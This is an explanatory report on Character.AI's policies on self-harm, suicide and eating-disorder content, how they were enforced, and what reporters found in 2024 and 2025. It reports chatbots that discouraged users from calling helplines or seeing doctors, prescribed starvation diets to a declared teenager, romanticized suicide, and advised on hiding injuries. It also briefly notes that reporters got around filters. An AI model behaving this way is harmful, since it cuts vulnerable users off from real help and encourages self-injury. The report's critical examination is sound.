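# Character.AI's rules on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, and the chatbots found on its platform

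## The platform and what its written rules said

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with AI characters, most of them written by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, and the service opened in 2022. It had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, more than half of them aged 24 or younger, according to press and web-traffic figures cited in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026).

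Character.AI's rules forbid content that glorifies self-harm or eating disorders, but in late 2024 reporters at the news site Futurism found dozens of public characters devoted to self-harm, suicide and anorexia. Whether this was a failure of enforcement depends on what the rules said at the time, which is not entirely clear, and on what the company's tools could detect.

### How characters are made and found

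Making a character takes no programming. The user fills in a name, a short description that serves as a subtitle in listings, and a greeting that opens every chat. They can also add a longer description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000, where they can set out a personality in detail. Lee and Joseph crawled about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025 and found a long description on 33% of them and a definition on only 4%. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) notes that most characters on services of this kind do not show their definitions to visitors, so the 4% figure may be too low.

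The company's own large language model (a program that generates text from patterns learned in training) powers the conversations, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The model writes every reply after the greeting in the character's voice, and the Welsh government's guide for families, Hwb's *Character.AI*, notes that it stays in role. The character's creator does not approve these replies. A rule about what users may post therefore covers the few lines a user writes for a character, but not the unlimited text the model can generate. Responsibility for the model's text is a matter of litigation. In the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), two Texas families alleged that the company alone programs and controls the characters.

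Creators can keep a character private or make it public, according to *Character.AI* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Anyone with an account can chat with a public character. Futurism found the eating-disorder characters it reported on through simple keyword searches. In 2024 an American could join at 13, although Apple's app store rated the app 17+. Until the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, teenagers and adults could use the same search box, though the company says it shows teenagers a narrower set of characters.

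### The rule texts in date order

The Terms of Service are the contract each user accepts. The separate Community Guidelines state more plainly what users may post or create. According to Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of the contract, the current Terms incorporate the Guidelines, so a user who breaks the Guidelines also breaks the contract.

Character.AI's earliest documented rules on self-harm and suicide are in its Terms. *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, by Maggie Harrison Dupré for Futurism, paraphrases the Terms as having forbidden the glorification or promotion of self-harm and suicide since at least October 2023. Two other Futurism reports quote the Terms directly. One, from November 2024, quotes a ban on content that "glorifies self-harm", with "eating disorders" among the examples, and a later one gives the phrase as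 "glorifies self-harm, including self-injury". Together, the quotations indicate a ban on content that glorifies self-harm, including self-injury and eating disorders. Neither quotation includes the word "promotes", though it may well appear elsewhere in the Terms.

Character.AI had Community Guidelines by about the end of 2024, when a company statement quoted by Dupré referred to user inputs that violate "our Terms or Community Guidelines". Their clause on self-harm is on record only from 11 May 2026, in *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that stores copies of companies' policies. Under the heading "Support Wellbeing", the company asks users to "be mindful when discussing sensitive topics like self-harm, eating disorders, or suicide". It prohibits "promotion, glorification, or encouragement" of these topics, saying that they can be triggering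 or dangerous, and extends the ban to "extreme fitness content and body shaming that could promote eating disorders". ConductAtlas found the same text when it captured the page again on 21 October 2026, although it had not run its identity check on that second copy.

It is unknown when the company first published this clause. ConductAtlas lists 11 May 2026 as both the document's last update and the day tracking began, so the date probably reflects the start of tracking rather than a revision by the company. Its *Version history* of the Terms starts on 15 March 2026, too late to show the 2023 wording, and the version it now holds is dated 27 August 2025. No archived company page in these records shows that the "Support Wellbeing" clause existed in 2024. The older, narrower sentence in the Terms is therefore the fair standard for judging the characters that reporters found that year.

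### Glorify, promote, encourage, depict

"Glorify" refers to how something is portrayed. A profile that calls a shared death beautiful glorifies suicide even if it doesn't urge anyone to do anything. "Encourage" means urging someone towards something, so a character that presses a user to eat less encourages disordered eating, even in flat language that never praises thinness. "Promote" is broader and covers presenting something as worth taking up, whether or not it is glamorized. "Depict" means only showing something.

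The differences matter for the pro-anorexia "coach", a type of character that treats anorexia as a goal and sets the user a regime. Futurism had no doubt that such characters broke the Terms, and that is the natural reading, since they hold up extreme thinness as an ideal. But a creator could have argued that a diet plan doesn't glorify anything. The 2026 clause makes that argument much harder. It covers encouragement, and its last sentence prohibits fitness content that "could" promote an eating disorder, whatever the author intended.

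The self-harm clause does not use the word "depict". The omission looks deliberate, because the same Guidelines, as ConductAtlas records them, bar "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence". In its October 2024 safety update, which Futurism quotes, the company promised stronger guardrails around the "promotion or depiction of self-harm or suicide". So far as these quotations show, the company was then trying to filter more than its written rules banned users from writing.

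There are good reasons to let people talk about suicide while forbidding its promotion. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, warn that a system that cuts off a conversation may abandon a user in crisis, which can itself be harmful. They also describe QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), a method in which trained laypeople ask outright whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves. A ban on the subject would block both that question and the answer. Wei and colleagues add, about fiction, that a world of only good or inoffensive characters would lack depth, and they do not argue for removing every unsafe conversation.

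Kelly Green, a suicide researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dupré that the more time a person spends thinking about suicide, the more that thinking reinforces itself. Unlike a novel about despair, a role-play responds to the reader and can run every night for months with the reader inside the story. Green's point weakens the case for treating endless interactive depiction like a chapter in a book, though it does not defeat the case for allowing discussion.

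The wording leaves at least two kinds of character in doubt. One is the fictional figure with suicidal thoughts, such as a manga character whose death wish is part of the original story. A faithful profile has to mention it. Whether the mention glorifies suicide depends on its tone and, even more, on what the model writes once a user joins in, which nobody can tell from the profile. The violence rule covers only "real-world" violence, while the self-harm clause has no such limit, so it apparently applies to fiction, but it gives creators no further guidance. JanitorAI, a rival platform, has tried to be more exact. Its rules allow a character to have a history of self-harm, or to engage in it within a serious narrative, provided the portrayal does not glamorize, normalize, fetishize or encourage the behavior. Moderators would still disagree about what counts as "serious", but that is the right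 question for them to consider.

The rules are harder to apply to amateur "support" characters, whose profiles offer comfort, and sometimes claimed expertise, to people who are suicidal or have an eating disorder. On its face, such a profile does the opposite of promoting harm, and none of the verbs applies to it. A different rule might apply, since ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition* records that the Guidelines tell users not to give or receive medical advice on the platform. It is unclear whether a sympathetic "virtual boyfriend" gives medical advice. Alexis Conasan, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Futurism that dietary recommendations widely thought healthy for the general public can be really harmful to her patients. Because the 2026 clause tests for effect, a well-meaning support character could breach it by giving such advice.

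### The tools of enforcement

The company says in its Guidelines that it filters content through "both automated moderation and human review" and builds limits into its models, according to ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*. ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Framework Disclosure* finds no operational detail in the company's Safety Center overview, so outsiders have to infer how each tool works from company statements and tests.

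**Blocklists** can screen characters before anyone chats with them. Software compares the words of a profile with a list of forbidden terms and stops or flags a match. The company told Futurism that it used both industry-standard lists and its own, which it regularly expanded, and that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day. No staff could read that many profiles, so some automatic screening is unavoidable. Blocklists are fast, but they match words without regard to meaning. They miss respelled terms, in-group nicknames, and profiles that contain no telltale word. They also catch harmless profiles, because a recovery character uses the same vocabulary as a pro-anorexia one, so the company has to either block both or send both to a human. Still, a character that turns up in a simple keyword search contains a word that a list could have matched, so disguised wording can't explain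 why it stayed up.

A **classifier** is an automated filter that estimates whether a message breaks a rule. It can check the user's messages (inputs) or the chatbot's replies (outputs). eSafety treats these checks as separate safeguards. It faulted the companion apps Chub AI and Nomi for failing to check inputs and outputs across all their models, and Chai for failing to check outputs across all its models.

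Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish users' explicit statements of suicidal intent from implicit signals, such as a sense of being a burden or of belonging nowhere, which contain no alarming word and are harder to detect. Past behavior is the best predictor, but most AI systems have no access to it. Role-play also makes detection harder because the same sentence may be a line of dialogue or a confession, and a classifier that reads one message at a time has little basis for telling which.

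On the model's side, the filter checks a reply before the user sees it or as it appears. This is the only tool that deals directly with what the company's own model writes, and it can catch a harmful reply from a character whose profile contains nothing harmful. In a Safety Center passage quoted by Protect Young Eyes, a review site for parents, the company says it applies "additional and more conservative classifiers" to the replies that under-18s receive. According to Dupré, when the filter caught a reply in 2024, a notice told the user that the AI sometimes "generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines", and the user could then carry on or ask for another reply. Neither the character nor the conversation was removed. Because the model words each new reply differently, the filter could make a mistake each time the user asked for another. The model's training may also make the filter's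 task harder. Wei and colleagues note that many character platforms tune their models to stay in persona and to speak less guardedly, which can weaken safety training.

**The crisis pop-up** points the user to a suicide helpline. In its October 2024 announcement, the company said that "certain phrases related to self-harm or suicide" in a user's message would trigger it. Like a blocklist, a phrase trigger can miss a close paraphrase. The company did not mention eating disorders in that announcement or in the December 2024 one that Axios quotes, so a user discussing starvation with a pro-anorexia character might never see a notice. The pop-up also takes no action against the character. Even specialists are poor at predicting suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four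 will die by suicide in the next couple of years. Such an error rate would make account bans intolerable, but a helpline notice shown by mistake does almost no harm, which is a reason to have the trigger fire often.

**User reports** add human judgment and context that software lacks. A person can see that a "coach" is sinister even when each of its sentences is bland. But a report comes only after someone has met the character and objected to it. Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating disorder prevention at the University of Michigan, told Futurism that users who seek out such characters are "probably already at high risk". Those users are unlikely to report them. If a creator keeps a character private, nobody else can see it to report it.

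**Removal** ends all access to a character, unlike a pop-up or filtered reply, but the company must first detect the character by one of the other means. Under the Guidelines, the company may take down content, issue warnings, suspend accounts or, in serious cases, ban users permanently and report them to law enforcement. The Terms let it close an account without prior notice. Removal also leaves the model unchanged. If a character consists of a subtitle and a greeting, its creator, or anyone who remembers those lines, can recreate it under another name.

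## What reporters found in late 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, Futurism published Dupré's three investigations of these characters, one each on suicide, eating disorders and self-harm. Each time, Futurism looked for characters on the theme, chatted with some of them and showed the conversations to a specialist.

The suicide report came out about a week after the company's safety update of 22 October 2024. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) dates the eating-disorder report to 25 November and the self-harm report to 7 December in its reference list. So all three reports describe the platform after the company promised stronger guardrails. The company made that promise in response to a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, who alleged that one of its characters had played a part in the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

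### Suicide-themed characters

Dupré found dozens of public profiles about suicide. Some glamorized it, and others claimed "expertise" in suicide prevention or crisis intervention, though nothing suggested a real expert had written any of them. Several seemed meant for teenagers, including one for a "caring and clingy boyfriend" who would help the user cope with suicidal thoughts.

The most used was "ANGST Scaramouche", based on a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, with 1.5 million logged chats. Its profile offered "empathetic support and guidance" to people with depression and suicidal thoughts, but its greeting put the user in a scene where they were about to attempt suicide. Its chat count was far higher than the median of 373 in Lee and Joseph's crawl, but far lower than the 457 million for the most popular character, another version of Scaramouche.

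Dupré tested the crisis pop-up in a first round of 16 conversations with characters that promised support to people in distress. It appeared in three of them, and only in response to two very specific phrases. Many other plain statements of suicidal intent did not trigger it. When the pop-up did appear, Dupré could ignore it and continue the conversation. She found that users could also get around the separate warning on filtered replies.

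The chatbots that were described as supporters gave poor support. "Conforto", with more than 15,200 chats, had a profile claiming it was skilled in crisis intervention. When Dupré expressed suicidal intent, it never suggested calling a helpline or telling someone close to her. The creator of "Angel to Dead" had written a profile suggesting that users ask what resources exist for people with suicidal thoughts. When Dupré asked for a helpline, the company's model generated the reply "You have me, why do you need other humans".

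One chatbot was based on Osamu Dazai, a character in the manga *Bungo Stray Dogs*. The character shares his name with a Japanese novelist who died in a double suicide in 1948. The chatbot's profile described a 15-year-old with "a dream of a shared suicide" and prompted users to ask about it. The company's filter caught some of the replies. After Dupré worked around the filter, the chatbot wrote romantic accounts of dying together, even though she had given her age as 15.

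Kelly Green, the suicide researcher who reviewed the conversations, thought such characters might especially attract teenagers who are reluctant to talk to adults. "You roll the dice with what this thing might say back to you", she told Dupré. She was also skeptical that AI could relieve loneliness in suicidal people, since feeling cut off from actual people is often part of their trouble.

### Pro-anorexia characters

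For the eating-disorder report, Futurism used an account with its age set to 16. One chatbot, "4n4 Coach", had more than 13,900 chats. "4n4" is a respelling of "ana", an old online shorthand for anorexia, but its profile described an ordinary weight-loss coach. The bot's greeting was "I am here to make you skinny."

The reporter entered a height and weight at the low end of the healthy range, then a goal weight that would have made a 16-year-old dangerously underweight. The character approved of the goal and set a punishing exercise routine and a diet far below what US dietary guidelines advise for girls of that age.

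The profile of "Ana" called the character "anorexic", and in its greeting the chatbot said it would take charge of the user's meals and exercise. Given the same healthy figures, and without the reporter proposing a dangerous goal, it replied that the user should not stay at that weight. It confirmed this when the reporter questioned it. This is stronger evidence than the exchange with "4n4 Coach", in which the reporter proposed the goal and the model may merely have gone along with it.

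Futurism also tried characters that offered comfort or recovery. "Streamer bf comfort", a "virtual boyfriend" for people with eating disorders, had over 2,600 chats. When the reporter mentioned calling a helpline, the character forbade it and insisted that only it could help. When asked about seeing a doctor, it replied that doctors "don't know anything about eating disorders". Other characters, which described themselves as experts, gave diet advice instead of referring the user to professional care. Alexis Conasan, the eating-disorder therapist who looked at the screenshots, said people with these illnesses need treatment from trained professionals, and that a creator's good intentions don't guarantee sound advice.

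Other characters make the illness part of a romantic role-play. In one, the anime-inspired "Eijiro Kirishima" is dating the user, who has a binge eating disorder. In another, "Archie" finds out that the user has relapsed and takes them in his arms.

Kendrin Sonneville, the Michigan researcher, called the transcripts "disturbing" but was careful not to claim too much from them. Researchers have not yet studied the effects of pro-anorexia messages from chatbots in any depth. They know that older kinds of pro-anorexia content raise the risk of disordered eating and worsen body image. Sonneville expected a chatbot to deliver a higher "dose" because the conversation continues and adapts to what the person wants to know. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but nobody had measured it.

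### Self-harm role-play

Futurism set its account's age to 14 for the self-harm report. Basic keyword searches turned up dozens of characters, which together had hundreds of thousands of chats. Many of the scenes took place in classrooms or involved parents, so Futurism inferred that young people had written them or were the intended audience.

The report describes at length one conversation with a character whose profile said that it "struggles with self-harm" and could support others who did. The character opened with a graphic scene of its own self-injury. When the reporter claimed to self-harm too, the character became warmer and treated the habit as a bond between them. It later answered a question about hiding injuries from family. No content warning or helpline pop-up appeared, even after the reporter wrote of being unable to stop. This contradicted the company's description of the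 pop-up. Unlike in its suicide report, Futurism did not say how many conversations had a pop-up and how many did not, so it is unclear how often the pop-up failed to appear.

The psychologist Jill Emanuele, a board member of the Anxiety and Depression Association of America, worried most that a teenager whose self-harm is met with tenderness in such scenes may conclude that self-harm is how to get care, and that romance makes this idea more appealing. She also noted that a character is available at any hour, while people have limits, which could encourage dependency.

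Lee and Joseph came across the same kind of scene without looking for it. They used software to group greetings by theme, with at least 250 greetings in each group. In one group, someone catches the user self-harming and then comforts them. Lee and Joseph called the theme "possibly alarming", but also saw in it a search for support that users may not have in real life. The finding suggests that Futurism's examples were more than a few isolated cases.

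### Characters imitating dead teenagers

In the same week as the suicide report, The Telegraph found characters imitating two British teenagers, Carroll reported in *'A gut punch'* (2024). One was Molly Russell, who took her own life in 2017, aged 14, after viewing posts about suicide and depression online. The other was Brianna Ghey, 16, whom two teenagers murdered in 2023. The foundation in Molly's memory called the characters an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation", according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*.

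These characters most plainly broke a different rule in the Terms, which also forbid users to "impersonate any person or entity". Neither report describes what the Molly Russell character wrote about suicide, so it is unclear whether it glorified her death. But a well-known name is about the easiest thing for a blocklist to catch. Futurism reported that in March 2025 Garcia's legal team found several characters on the platform that used the likeness of her son, Sewell Setzer. By then the company had been defending itself in court over his death for about five months. Fortune (2025) pointed out that earlier characters had imitated the two British teenagers.

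Much of what was published in 2025 about eating-disorder characters repeated the 2024 findings without repeating the searches. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) states in the present tense that Character.AI hosts "dozens" of characters promoting anorexia. Its only source for this is Futurism's November 2024 report, which gave no such count. It also attributes the remark about doctors to these characters in general, although Futurism reported it from a single virtual boyfriend. The commentary is not evidence of what was on the platform in September 2025.

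A *Teen Vogue* article drew on work by the research firm Graphika, which found that some people with eating disorders build anorexia coaches themselves, on character platforms generally. A creator who breaks the rule may therefore be one of the people it is meant to protect. The article also looked at how characters can help in recovery.

### Which rules four of the characters broke

Futurism treated all its examples as failures of enforcement. Some clearly were, but others fit the wording of the rules less well. The table applies the Terms as they stood in 2024, then the 2026 Guidelines to see whether the later wording would settle the doubtful cases.

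| Character | Terms in 2024 (ban on glorifying self-harm, including eating disorders) | Guidelines in 2026 (ban on promotion, glorification or encouragement) |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana", an anorexia coach | Breach | Breach |
| Osamu Dazai, who dreams of a shared suicide | Probable breach | Breach |
| "Conforto", a self-described crisis supporter | No breach in the profile | No breach of this clause; perhaps of the rule on medical advice |
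| "Archie", a romance about the user's eating disorder | Arguable | Arguable |

"Ana" is easy to judge because its profile presents anorexia as the coach's qualification, and the illness isn't part of a story. In its greeting, the chatbot offers to help the user reach the same standard. "4n4 Coach" is nearly as clear, but a moderator would need to recognize the name or read the greeting, since the description alone could belong to a legitimate fitness character.

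The Dazai character is easier to defend, because the death wish comes from the manga. Noam Shazeer, the company's co-founder, made a similar general argument in a 2023 interview, when he called AI characters "just entertainment" and asked what standard people hold a comic book to. But the profile also presents death as something to long for, by calling the shared suicide a dream and prompting the user to ask about it. The replies clearly glorified suicide, although the company's model wrote them and Dupré had worked to get them.

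The rules fit "Conforto" worst. Nothing in its profile praises or urges suicide, and the ban on medical advice that ConductAtlas (2026) records may not apply to it. Removing every such character would also have a downside. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that emotional support was the main reason teenagers gave for starting to use Character.AI. One who had seen "countless therapists" wrote that everything changed after finding the app. These are self-reports from people who chose to post, and they do not show that the support helped.

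The problem with "Conforto" was in the conversation, where a person declared an intention to die and was not told where to find help. No rule for creators covers that failure. The company's standard for its own replies, which the BBC quoted from its safety center, was that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". By that standard, the company is at fault, whatever the creator wrote.

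"Archie" is the hardest to judge. The scene shows a relapse followed by an embrace, with no statement that the illness is good. Emanuele's objection to self-harm romances applies here too, since the relapse is rewarded with affection. A moderator could apply JanitorAI's ban on fetishizing or normalizing self-harm to a scene like this much more easily than a ban on glorifying it.

In *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*, Dupré paraphrased the Terms as forbidding "depictions" of suicide and self-harm as well as their glorification. The word "depictions" does not appear in the sentences Futurism quoted directly. If the paraphrase is exact, the greeting of "ANGST Scaramouche" clearly broke the Terms, and "Archie" probably did too. But every serious story about suicide on the platform would also have broken them, and it is doubtful that the company ever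 meant to ban those.

### Limits of the tests

Futurism searched for harmful characters. Its reporting shows that they existed and that a teenager could reach them in a few seconds, but not how common they were among the millions of characters on the site. Lee and Joseph thought the significant majority of the site was "relatively benign fanfiction", though they read only the characters' greetings, not the conversations that followed.

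The reporters also steered the conversations by supplying the dangerous weight goal, claiming to self-harm and working around filters. These tests therefore show what the system allowed when pushed, though a real user in trouble might do all of the same things. The reporters did not influence the profiles and greetings, which existed before they typed anything. They also did not push for the replies that advised against helplines, which followed questions any worried person might ask.

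Researchers who want to measure typical behavior choose their characters differently. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI and collected 1,586 exchanges. It used two neutral companion characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, because openly toxic ones could inflate the harm rate. About 47% of the replies were emotionally neutral and 15% were caring. Leaving out toxic characters makes the experiment cleaner, but it also gives a less accurate picture of what people use. One of the characters it passed over, "Alice the Bully", had 259 million chats in Lee and Joseph's crawl, the fourth-highest total on the site.

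One person can start many chats with the same character, so the number of chats doesn't show how many people used it. It also doesn't show their ages or what they talked about. In the crawl, 1.6% of characters accounted for more than 80% of all interactions, so a list of several dozen characters could represent a great deal of use or hardly any. "4n4 Coach" had 13,900 chats, about 37 times the median, so it was not obscure, but those chats might have come from a few thousand people or a few hundred.

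The figure of three pop-ups in 16 conversations comes from a small sample of one kind of character, and it was soon out of date because the pop-up began to appear more often after Dupré sent the company her questions. The 2024 reports show that accounts with a declared teenage age could reach this material, but they did not include an adult account for comparison, so they don't show whether the company was already treating teenagers differently. Dupré made that comparison in early 2025 for *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, trying popular fandom and celebrity characters from accounts set to 14, 16, 17 and over 18. Nobody can now repeat the 2024 conversations from an account with a declared age of 14 or 16, because the company has ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting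 lawsuits*, linked that change to the lawsuits against the company.

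## What the company said, removed and changed

Character.AI announced safety changes between October 2024 and November 2025, most of them for minors. It also deleted some characters for breaking its rules. In the cases reporters could follow, it mostly removed characters they had pointed out, and similar ones stayed up.

### The October 2024 update

The company publicized its first update on X on 23 October 2024, a day after Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024) quotes the announcement, in which the company wrote that it had hired a head of trust and safety, a head of content policy and more safety engineers over the previous six months. The crisis pop-up was already running. The company still planned to adjust its models for minors, detect users' rule-breaking messages more reliably,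 revise the disclaimer on every chat and notify users after an hour-long session.

According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, Character.AI also wrote that it removed characters that broke its Terms "proactively, and in response to user reports". It said it had just deleted "a group of Characters that have been flagged as violative" and would add them to its custom blocklists. Users lost their chat histories with those characters.

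The company did not specify which characters it had deleted, but one paying subscriber complained on Reddit that every chat with a Targaryen theme had vanished, although there was "nothing inappropriate" in them. The chatbot at the center of Garcia's lawsuit imitated Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the deletions may therefore have had more to do with the lawsuit, or with copyright, than with what the characters wrote about self-harm. Dupré later recounted that when Futurism asked in December why *Harry Potter* and *Game of Thrones* characters had disappeared, the company again referred to a group "flagged as violative". That phrase is not evidence that the company had removed any characters for glorifying suicide.

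About a week after the October update, Dupré sent the company detailed questions about the suicide-themed characters. The company did not answer, but soon afterwards more phrases began to trigger the pop-up for users in distress, which suggests that her questions had prompted the company to add them. A close variant of one of the new phrases still did not trigger it. Every profile she had found was still live when her article appeared.

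### A roadmap and a partial clean-up

In mid-November the company published a roadmap called "The Next Chapter", which *Character.AI Unveils Future Roadmap* (Wang, 2024) summarized on 14 November. Much of the roadmap's safety section repeated the October plans, but the company now promised minors a separate model "with stricter guidelines", whereas in October it had promised only changes to its models. It gave no firm timeline.

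Dupré tested the platform again for her article on the roadmap. The company seemed to have cracked down on the word "suicide" in profiles, but she could still reopen old conversations with some of the suicide-themed characters and start new ones. Profiles that claimed expertise in "crisis intervention" were still up, and some of those characters immediately began a scene about suicidal thoughts. She also wrote that the pop-up's performance had hardly changed, which seems inconsistent with her earlier report that it had started to appear more often. She gave no count this time, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

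Restricting one word changes a character's public description but not how the model plays the character. It may also make the character harder to find, which helps keep teenagers away but hinders moderators who search by keyword.

Later in November, Futurism sent the company a list of pro-anorexia characters, and this time the company replied, through a crisis public relations firm. It promised to remove any characters on the list that violated its Terms. It deleted "4n4 Coach" and "Ana" but left some of the others online without explaining why. It may have decided that some were within the rules, which would have been defensible for a romance like "Archie".

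Futurism found two similar characters still active, and the company's failure to remove them is much harder to defend. One, "Anna", greeted users with a promise to help them become skinny, in nearly the same words as "4n4 Coach". The other was called "Skinny AI". The company could hardly put an ordinary name like Anna on a blocklist, but it could have searched for greetings like the one it had just deleted, as its October promise about blocklists roughly implied.

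In December Futurism asked the company about the self-harm characters and had heard nothing by the time it published.

### The teen model and the new filters

The company announced its separate model for teenagers on 12 December 2024, days after two Texas families sued it. Axios reported that the company had developed the model over the previous month. A spokesperson called the model "more conservative" in CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*, and the company said the limits were tightest on romantic content. Those limits could have affected the characters that mix self-harm with romance, although the company did not mention such characters.

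Character.AI also announced new classifiers for users' messages and for the model's replies. According to TechCrunch's *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens*, the software would filter users' rule-breaking messages out of the conversation, while CBS News reported that the company would end the conversation. Ending it could cut off someone in distress as they disclosed something. Admitting to self-harm isn't glorifying it, so a good classifier would let the message through and show the helpline notice, but a crude one might not.

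The company argued that bad replies often resulted from users trying to get them, so it also stopped users from editing a character's replies. Until then, a user could rewrite a reply, and the model would take the edit into account in later replies. Dominic Perella, the acting chief executive, told TechCrunch that the algorithm should guard against a user who takes a conversation in a dangerous direction, and gave self-harm as "the most obvious example".

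This explanation fits the exchange with "4n4 Coach", but not "Ana" or the self-harm characters that opened with a graphic scene, because their creators had set the direction before any user arrived. Filtering users' messages would not stop these greetings. The company would need to check the greetings themselves or remove the characters.

TechCrunch also reported a new notice on characters that people had labeled "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor", telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. Of the changes, this one came closest to addressing the problem of amateur support characters. "Conforto" claimed crisis skills but used none of those titles, so it may not have received the notice. The notice also doesn't make a character mention a helpline.

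Teenagers got the stricter model only if the company knew their age. A spokesperson told CBS News that users reported their own ages and that the site had tools to stop anyone who failed the age check from trying again. A 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult on the first attempt would get the adult model.

The evidence on whether the filters worked is limited. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that Kentucky's attorney general alleges characters encouraged users to starve and cut themselves in 2025, after the company had announced the new classifiers, but that the circumstances of those chats are unclear. The journalist Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behavior in October 2026, after the company had added further safety measures,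 and could not. That result is consistent with better filters, but one person's test is weak evidence that nobody else would get a harmful reply.

### Fewer characters for minors, then no open-ended chat

Dupré compared accounts in early 2025 and found that accounts with a teenager's age could no longer reach characters based on celebrities or popular series such as *Twilight*. An adult account could still use all of them. The company did not reply when she asked why. She suggested it might be trying to limit its legal liability, since both lawsuits against it involved such chatbots.

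The restriction may have kept some minors away from suicide-themed characters by accident. A broad block on fictional franchises could have covered both "ANGST Scaramouche" and the Osamu Dazai character. Dupré did not report testing either one. Such a block would have missed characters like "Ana" and "Conforto", which belonged to no franchise.

The company later described a content-based filter that hides characters "related to sensitive or mature topics" from teenagers, according to text stored by ConductAtlas. To do this, the filter has to identify characters about self-harm or eating disorders. The company could have sent those same characters to human reviewers to check against the Terms. Many would have passed, because a sensitive topic isn't a violation, but reviewers would have had a far shorter list to read.

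In March 2025 the company introduced Parental Insights, a weekly email about a teenager's use of the platform. According to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025), it lists the teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each. It doesn't include any messages, and parents receive it only if the teenager signs up and enters a parent's email address. A parent might be alarmed by a character named "Skinny AI" but would probably see nothing wrong with "Anna". Julia Freeland Fisher, who researches innovation in education at the Clayton Christensen Institute, considered the tool somewhat useful because heavy chatbot use can itself be a warning sign.

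On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their time on the app, according to The Record's *Character.AI to prevent minors from accessing its chatbots*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change would affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users. The 10% figure is probably too low if it is based on the ages users gave.

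The company attributed the decision to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". By that reasoning, better filters could not have solved the problem. This may be right, since Jill Emanuele had worried about dependency as well as harmful replies. But it also let the company avoid discussing how well its controls had worked. Dupré noted in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. As recently as August, the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved using the app.

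To enforce the ban, the company planned to estimate users' ages with its own tool, which analyzes their chats and connected accounts. This was a real improvement over asking for a birth date. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks and concerns about harms the ban would not address. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia, called the ban a step in the right direction but pointed out that the design features that make people emotionally dependent remained for adults.

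A later search for another forbidden theme suggests that the company's approach to removals had not changed much. In December 2024, Futurism flagged characters based on real school shooters, and the company deleted the ones Futurism named in its email. When Futurism searched again in March 2026, it quickly found more, including several based on the same killers and listed under their full names. One account had 24 characters based on real mass killers. This doesn't prove that pro-anorexia characters were still up, but they would be harder to block than characters listed under a killer's full name.

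The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It plans to sell its app and data for $32 million, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026).

### Which changes enforced the rule

The Terms forbid glorifying self-harm, whatever the user's age. Removing or blocking forbidden content enforces that rule, but leaving it up where fewer people can reach it does not.

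| Change | Whom it affected | Effect on the content rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting flagged characters, from October 2024 | Everyone | Enforced it, for those characters only |
| Crisis pop-up, 2024 | Everyone | None; it offered help |
| Restricting "suicide" in profiles, November 2024 | Everyone | Enforced it in part; some of the characters still worked |
| Classifiers for messages and replies, December 2024 | Mainly teenagers | Enforced it within chats; profiles stayed up |
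| Blocking celebrity and franchise characters, early 2025 | Under-18s | None; it narrowed access |
| Parental Insights, March 2025 | Families who signed up | None; it informed parents |
| Ending open-ended chat, November 2025 | Under-18s | None; it narrowed access |

Narrowing access was still worth doing because it protected the youngest users without waiting for moderators to find every bad character. The 2025 ban probably did more for those users than any blocklist could. But adults also have eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the ban did nothing for them.

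### Too many characters to read

The company's best defense is that users created hundreds of thousands of characters every day. At 30 seconds per profile, moderators would need nearly 1,700 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts, every day to review 200,000 profiles. The company called itself "a small team" in a March 2025 blog post, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

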